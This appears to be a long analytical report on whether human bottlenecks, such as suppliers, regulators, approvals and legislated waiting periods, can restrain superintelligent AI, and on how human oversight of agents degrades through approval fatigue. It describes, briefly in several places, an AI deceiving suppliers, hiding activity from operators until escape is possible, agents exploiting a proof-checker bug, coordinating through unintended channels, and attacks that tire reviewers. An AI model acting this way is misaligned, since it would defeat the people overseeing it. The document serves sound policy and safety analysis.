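The same reader saw an important limit to this argument, which is that a prototype in one laboratory rarely changes the world unless it can copy itself or influence powerful people. For example, engineered plants that turned seawater into fresh water could spread across a desert coast, but a better jet engine would still need a factory. Constantin agreed that an AI able to run its own experiments might not need companies' private data. But in 2024 she expected that within a few years robots would manage only some laboratory work,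 such as moving liquids and photographing results. She thought a robot that could do everything a chemist does was much further off.

Even a new company would depend on things that other people control.

| What it would need | Who controls it | How it might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and electricity | Data-centre owners, chipmakers, power companies | Pay for them with money it earns |
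| Materials | Mines, chemical suppliers, shipping firms, customs officers | Order them through a company |
| Equipment | Manufacturers, and governments that license exports | Buy it, or design something simpler to build |
| Legal standing | Legislatures, courts, company registries, banks | Act through a company that people own and direct |
| Hands | Workers, contract laboratories, robot owners | Hire people, then build robots |

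None of these requires everyone's cooperation. Suppose 50 laboratories could make a certain chemical, and each had a 90% chance of refusing an order for it, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 would refuse is about 0.5%, compared with 90% if only one laboratory could make it. So people could restrain the system more easily where there are few suppliers. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

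Refusals also restrain the system much more when they are not independent. If a law bans the order, all 50 laboratories may refuse for the same reason, and a more persuasive email would not help. The system could order from a country without that law, but it would then need to get the product across a border. A drug developer has even less choice, because each country normally has one regulator that decides whether the drug can be sold there.

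Robots could eventually do the physical work, but people would have to build many of the first ones in existing factories. The system would depend on people most at the start, when it also had the least money and equipment of its own. It would depend on them less as its machines became able to make and repair other machines.

Human bottlenecks are also an unreliable safeguard because laws would slow a well-behaved system more than a dangerous one. Amodei assumes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people, so legal constraints would slow it. An AI without such values could lie to suppliers or use stolen money. It would still need electricity and materials, so physical control over these supplies would matter more than laws.

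### Would the economy show it coming?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, expects bureaucracy to keep AI's economic effect small until bureaucracy suddenly stops mattering. He set out this view in a debate with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, about whether AI would transform the economy gradually before it became superintelligent (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

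Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would make little difference. The rest of the wait for a vaccine was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". An AI could learn to drive but could not put its cars on the road without approval. Governments could already raise output enormously by letting more people migrate and build houses, but they don't, and they might ban AI from building houses too. Yudkowsky therefore expected economic growth to stay close to its usual rate until AI could act without anyone's approval.

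In this view, the change would be abrupt because a partly capable AI would have reason to hold back. An AI that could hide only 95% of its activity from its operators would expect to be caught, so it would wait to act until it could hide everything. There might therefore be almost no sign of the change in the economy beforehand.

Christiano expected AI to become more useful gradually, and to speed up its own development well before it could escape human control. In the essay that Yudkowsky was criticising, he argued that by the time people left a process completely, their contribution to it would be modest, so their departure would not cause a sudden jump. That seems right for tasks people do because AI lacks the skill, since AI can take over more of the work each year. It fits approvals less well, because a drug company needs the regulator's signature just as much when AI does 99% of the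 work as when it does 10%.

Christiano accepted that a sudden jump could happen if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its ability, and later changed their minds. The same could happen elsewhere in the economy. Dropping a rule that kept AI out of an industry would have a much larger effect after ten years of AI improvement than after one.

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman went through the US economy industry by industry and argued that some large gains from AI are possible despite regulation. Robotic factories are legal, and companies can build them in places that welcome them. Warehouses and software face little regulation and together account for hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could carry out the AI's advice and serve many more people. He thought highly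 capable chatbots could more than double total output by working in sales and coaching people through manual jobs.

Yudkowsky replied that similar reasoning early in the COVID-19 pandemic would have wrongly predicted that some country would build vaccine factories long before approval and sell doses to anyone willing to pay, because doing so would have been very profitable. Shulman answered that medicine is one of the most regulated industries, and that he had correctly bet on vaccines arriving at record speed, though he had also lost a bet that the United States would control the pandemic. He argued that past economic growth already reflects a normal amount of human foolishness, so a forecast based on it does not need to assume that everything goes well.

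Five years later, software provides a partial test, because it is one of the least regulated industries on Shulman's list. AI agents have increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished output, partly because review is slow. So Yudkowsky was right that AI could become very capable before it had a large economic effect, but regulation has not been the main reason in software. If the obstacle is slow review rather than a legal ban, better AI could gradually remove it, as Christiano expected.

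### What could only experiments supply?

Genewein and colleagues, in their June 2026 report on progress beyond human-level AI, list seven things that might slow the approach to superintelligence:

- a shortage of good training data
- rising demand for money, chips and energy
- limits of today's neural networks
- research that becomes harder as the field matures
- an "abstraction barrier" that keeps AI within human concepts
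- the difficulty of evaluating superhuman systems
- deliberate slowdown by governments or the public

The report names a possible counter to each bottleneck but does not predict which will prove serious. Most would remain even if people worked faster or stopped objecting.

Research gets harder over time, and this is the bottleneck AI could most clearly ease. Keeping up the long-run rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could increase its number of AI researcher copies about 20-fold within hours by taking computing power from other work, though the copies would still have to wait for experiments.

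The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, so they inherit ideas such as force and gravity that people took centuries to develop. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If AI needs concepts that nobody has written about, it may have to find them in raw observations and test them against the physical world. The report calls this the "Embodied Bottleneck". The speed of experiments might then limit how fast AI becomes more intelligent, and some chemical reactions and biological processes are slow.

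The thought experiment does not show that AI is worse at this than people, who also needed new observations and more than two centuries to get from Newton to general relativity. Recent mathematical proofs by AI don't settle the question either, because people had already defined the problems. The report also notes that large groups of AI systems might outperform human organisations even if each system stayed within human concepts.

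Evaluation could become a human bottleneck if people are the only reliable judges. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, so AI may be able to help with the judging. But faster thinking may just produce more tricks if neither people nor software can tell them from real improvements.

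Deliberate slowdown is the limit people would control most directly. A serious accident could lead voters to demand strict rules, including licences for training larger models. Competition between countries works against such rules, because a country that slows down may fall behind its rivals, and developers may move to places with weaker oversight. Consistent international rules would be difficult to achieve, perhaps unrealistic, according to the report.

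### Does "temporarily" mean months, years or decades?

People who call human bottlenecks temporary rarely say how long they will last. The estimates below are judgements based on the cases above. They assume that a superintelligent system already exists and that it mostly obeys the law.

| Limit | Likely duration | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and paperwork | Days to months | A rule that a person must read and sign |
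| One company's refusal to cooperate | Months | Longer if no other company has what it holds |
| Recruiting patients | Months to years | More hospitals, or drugs that work better |
| A regulator's review of one product | Months | Years if a legislature has to change the rules |
| Public institutions without competitors | Years to decades | A crisis that makes delay intolerable |
| Factories and robots | Years at first | Machines that build other machines |
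| Experiments on slow diseases | Years, or decades for ageing | Early measurements that predict later health |
| A ban that governments enforce together | As long as they keep to it | One important country leaving the agreement |
| Chaos and physical law | Permanent | Nothing known |

The COVID-19 vaccines show how wide some of these ranges are. The same regulators who normally take years to see a vaccine through trials and approval did it in months once governments wanted it badly enough. Governments might feel similar pressure if a superintelligent system offered a cure for cancer, but probably not if it offered cheaper tax software.

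Even a short delay could matter if AI is improving very quickly. A 52-week drug trial would outlast the intelligence explosion in Forethought's example, so hospitals could still be testing drugs designed by much weaker systems. The human steps would delay one of the main benefits of superintelligence without preventing superintelligence itself.

### Which premises are untested?

The argument that AI will find ways around human limits assumes that extra intelligence makes a system much better at persuading institutions. Nobody knows how quickly persuasion improves with intelligence, or whether persuasion works on a committee that must follow written rules. Clever people have tried for decades to speed up housing and nuclear power projects, often without success. But there were few of them, and they could not study every official's objections or draft a thousand alternative proposals overnight.

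The bypass argument has some support in software, where an AI system needs few physical resources. Genewein and colleagues report that groups of agents that cannot reach a goal by ordinary means often start to coordinate and look for other ways, sometimes through unintended communication channels. No AI system has done the equivalent with factories, materials and workers.

Amodei's forecast for medicine assumes that better AI will need far fewer rounds of experiments. The AI-designed drug rentosertib can't yet confirm this, because its main results are not due until December 2029, and a single success could be luck. A stronger test would compare the failure rates of many AI-designed and conventional drugs in human trials. If AI-designed drugs fail just as often, AI will have sped up the design stage without reducing the number of attempts.

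The argument that institutions can hold back a superintelligent system assumes that they will keep refusing what it offers even when the benefits are very large. No government has yet had to refuse something as valuable as a cure for most cancers while a neighbouring country accepted it.

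## Should some human steps be kept on purpose?

A government would need a good reason to make its citizens wait for a cancer cure that neighbouring countries already had. Some delays are justified because they protect consent, safety or the ability to hold somebody responsible. Others are unintended, as when a clerk loses a form or an old database takes all night to produce a list.

### One step can do both

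Suppose that seven of the nine days in the vaccine example are spent waiting for the committee, which meets only every second week. A secretary then needs a day and a half to get a missing signature. In the last half-day, the committee discusses whether the study's tables could identify a patient, and tells the institute to leave out villages with fewer than ten cases.

The hospital could cut the wait to half a day, with no loss of protection for patients, by holding the committee's meeting online as soon as a request arrives and having software check the form. Abolishing the committee to save the remaining half-day would cost patients some protection.

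In this example the committee's work protects patients, and the time it takes is only a delay. Sometimes the time itself protects people. If patients have two weeks to withdraw their records from a study, faster software can't shorten that period without taking away some people's chance to object.

Accidental delays can also be useful. When British bank transfers took days, customers who realised a caller had tricked them had some time to stop the payment. In 2008, banks began offering transfers that took seconds, and fraudsters could then move the money on before the victim rang the bank. In October 2024, new rules let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. Ordinary payments still go through at once, so the deliberate delay inconveniences customers much less than the accidental one did.

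### What delay costs

Delay can harm people too, and its victims are harder to see. If doctors give the vaccine to 20,000 people a day and it causes a serious side effect in one of every 10,000, a nine-day wait for data means 18 more cases before anyone can issue a warning. The committee would hear about a privacy breach, but nobody would trace those 18 cases to its meeting schedule. The committee therefore has a reason to be more cautious than patients might want.

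Companies that keep human steps can lose business to faster rivals. MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* reports that Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at the business school, thinks the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person involved in decisions "that a machine could have made yesterday". Suppose two firms make spare parts. One needs three managers' signatures and five days to quote a price, and the other's AI quotes in a minute. A customer whose machine has broken down will probably buy from the second firm, even if its prices are occasionally wrong.

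Cheek doesn't apply this to every decision, and it works best where a firm pays for its own mistakes. The parts maker loses money if its AI quotes too low. But if a lender stops having people review the mortgage applications its AI refuses, it saves on wages, while the families it wrongly turns away bear most of the harm. Competition can therefore reward a firm for dropping a useful check as well as a useless one.

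### What a human step can protect

A delay gives people time to notice errors, even if nobody inspects each decision. Suppose a tax office's AI agent misreads a new rule and issues 500 wrong refunds an hour, and an employee notices after six hours. If the office pays refunds immediately, 3,000 wrong ones have already gone out, but if it holds every refund for a day, it can cancel them all.

A human step also gives people a chance to refuse. A government that wanted to audit every journalist who had criticised it would need many tax inspectors to go along, and any of them could refuse or tell a newspaper. If agents did the audits, the government would need only the few people who instruct the agents. Making the agents more accurate wouldn't solve this problem. Developers could train them to refuse such orders, but whoever controlled the training would then decide which orders they refused.

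### How a check stops working

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people often make poor supervisors of machines. Designers automate what they can and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An operator who rarely runs the machine by hand gets out of practice, yet has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even motivated people couldn't keep a close watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

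*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents. An agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. If nearly all the requests are harmless, the user learns that clicking "approve" is almost always right and stops reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Wanting the task finished is another reason to approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will do exactly what its plan describes.

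There are few measurements of how badly this affects people who supervise agents. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. A careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were fine, so the figure doesn't show that users have stopped reading them. The falling number of human interventions at Anthropic is ambiguous for the same reason.

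Medicine offers more direct evidence. In a 2017 study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a software reminder with each additional reminder in the same appointment. Those clinicians were ignoring advice rather than approving requests without checking them, but in both cases people paid less attention to each message when they received more of them.

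An organisation may not notice that a check has failed, because a signature looks the same whether or not the person read the document. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become a reflex long before any particular mistake gets through. The organisation may also have reasons not to look, since the signature still satisfies the law and leaves an employee to blame if something goes wrong.

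Training an agent on users' approvals can make the problem worse. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage questions. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop but haven't measured it. Attackers could also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. According to the same document, Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core weakness of current controls.

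### Fewer approvals for more serious actions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. Suppose one of an agent's 300 actions is harmful. If the agent asks about all 300, the reviewer will see the harmful one, but may be so tired that the chance of stopping it is only 10%. If software picks out the five riskiest actions, it might include the harmful one 80% of the time, and an alert reviewer might then stop it 90% of the time. The overall chance of stopping it would be 72%, with a sixtieth of the work for the reviewer. These percentages are invented for illustration.

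Mitchell and colleagues likewise treat expert attention as scarce. They propose letting an agent act freely within fixed limits, having software check whatever needs no judgement, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. The agent would stop for approval before any step with serious consequences. For instance, a company might let its agent draft emails and edit copies of files, but require a person's approval before it deletes the only copy of a database. Some platforms already offer different levels of approval. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation, or hand control to a person who can change the details before the agent continues.

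Someone still has to decide which actions are serious, and an agent or a fraudster may find ways around the definition. If payments above $10,000 need approval, six payments of about $8,300 can move $50,000 without it. The limit would have to apply to the total paid to one recipient over a week or a month.

Fewer approvals also make Bainbridge's problem worse, since reviewers get less practice. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want people to keep doing some of the work without AI and to rotate between tasks. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output. If a reviewer misses 12 of 20, the company can see a problem that it couldn't have found from any approval rate, and can give the reviewer a break or more training. But planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could misuse the results to decide who gets a bonus.

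People may adapt to agents without these remedies, as they learned not to trust every search result. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people's habits. Their reply is plausible, but they offer no trial showing that their remedies work. A company could run one by giving half its reviewers fewer requests and comparing how many planted errors each group caught.

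### Proposals to slow AI development on purpose

Most of these checks concern single actions, but some people in the AI industry want a delay in the development of AI itself. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Reece (2026) quotes their view that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.

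Dario Amodei went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a five-part US law that includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Amodei says even a short wait stops a new model from immediately improving its successor and gives human researchers more time to study it (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

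A wait of 60 days wouldn't set research back by 60 days, because the company could carry on with its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one. During a wait of w days, the company does only as much research as the new model would have helped it do in w/s days, so it loses:

w × (1 − 1/s) days

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
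|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days lost | 20 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days lost | 40 days lost | 60 days lost |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days lost | 54 days lost | 81 days lost |

The wait therefore holds back little progress while each model is a modest improvement, but much more if models start to improve each other very quickly, which is when Amodei most wants people to have time. The wait could still become a formality if the company obeyed the law but nobody studied the new model during the 60 days.

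On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit, on how far AI can surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Progress would then depend on evidence rather than a date, but a regulator can check a date much more easily than it can judge whether a safeguard is good enough.

In September, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct that will guide its AI models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that follows the code would wait for the hospital committee instead of looking for another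 way into the records. Some customers would value that, but others might switch to an agent that gets more done.

### Who would gain from a mandatory wait?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that customise the many small models for their own use could not. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, for example, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half.

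But Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. A start-up that adapts an existing model would be exempt. The charge is stronger for a new company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would have to pay for audits once it got close. The waiting period could help such a company if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, because then only the leader would have to wait.

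In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, by asking whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, which is a good reason for someone else to write the rules but doesn't show that a waiting period is a bad rule.

Others think the proposed wait is much too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that once AI is improving itself, it needs six more generations to become dangerous. A 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 84 days in total. Even Amodei's 60 to 90 days per generation would add only 12 to 18 months, and less if companies kept working with their older models.

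The risk that rivals won't wait is harder to answer. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models only a day before Amodei's essay. Amodei says the leading US developers are usually a few months apart at most, and usually lead China by no more than six to twelve months. If a 90-day wait set US companies back 30 days per model, a six-month lead would be gone after six models. If each model made research ten times as fast, the lead would be gone after only two models. Both estimates assume that Chinese developers could match the pace of US companies that didn't wait.

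### What could protect a deliberate step from competition?

A company that keeps a costly check while its competitors drop theirs may lose customers until it drops the check too. A law avoids this by imposing the same delay on everyone it covers. Governments can already impose delays in some cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials examined its capabilities. But by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, the United States had passed no new law to pace AI development. Laws can also preserve useless steps, so a legislature that requires a human check should probably also require tests of whether the check still catches anything.

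Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union has chosen a strict form of product liability. From 9 December 2026, people harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless.

Liability gives a company a reason to keep a human check, provided it can afford the damages. Suppose a human review costs $1 million a year and cuts the annual risk of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The review prevents an average of $2.5 million in damage a year, so a large company that would have to pay for the accident should keep it. A company worth $50 million can't lose more than that, so the review prevents an average loss of only $250,000 a year, and the company saves money by dropping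 it.

Compulsory insurance could change the small company's decision. An insurer covering the full $500 million would need to charge at least $5 million a year without the review but only $2.5 million with it, so the company would save money by keeping the reviewer. Steam power offers a precedent. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and factory owners accepted the inspections to get cover. But insurers had many boiler explosions to learn from, and they have little experience of accidents caused by advanced AI. No insurer could pay for the worst of these accidents.

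Amodei wants liability as well as regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is not enough on its own. Liability works best for harms that are common enough to predict and small enough to pay for. It does little to preserve a tax inspector's chance to refuse an order, because no customer would sue if that chance were lost.

Developers could also agree among themselves to wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each gains by cheating. Two AI companies might each prefer that both wait 60 days. But each has a reason not to wait, either to get ahead of a company that does or to avoid falling behind one that doesn't.

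An agreement can hold if each side can see what the other is doing and respond. Outsiders can easily see when a company releases a model, but not when its staff start using one for research. Amodei's plan therefore includes outside evaluators who would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors work inside large banks. An international agreement would need a similar arrangement in several countries. DigiconAsia reports that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compare the problem to arms control and accept that a pause could collapse if one side feared falling behind.

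Competition law is another obstacle in the United States, because rivals who agree to restrict what they produce may be breaking it. Sacks might not support an exemption for Amodei and Altman's companies. He told them to slow down if they wanted to, but not to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". On 29 September, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to police themselves.

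Companies may also benefit from being careful. Amodei says many people have joined Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that competitors become interested in a practice once they lose candidates over it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors think. Anthropic describes both steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends to pressure from investors and competitors.
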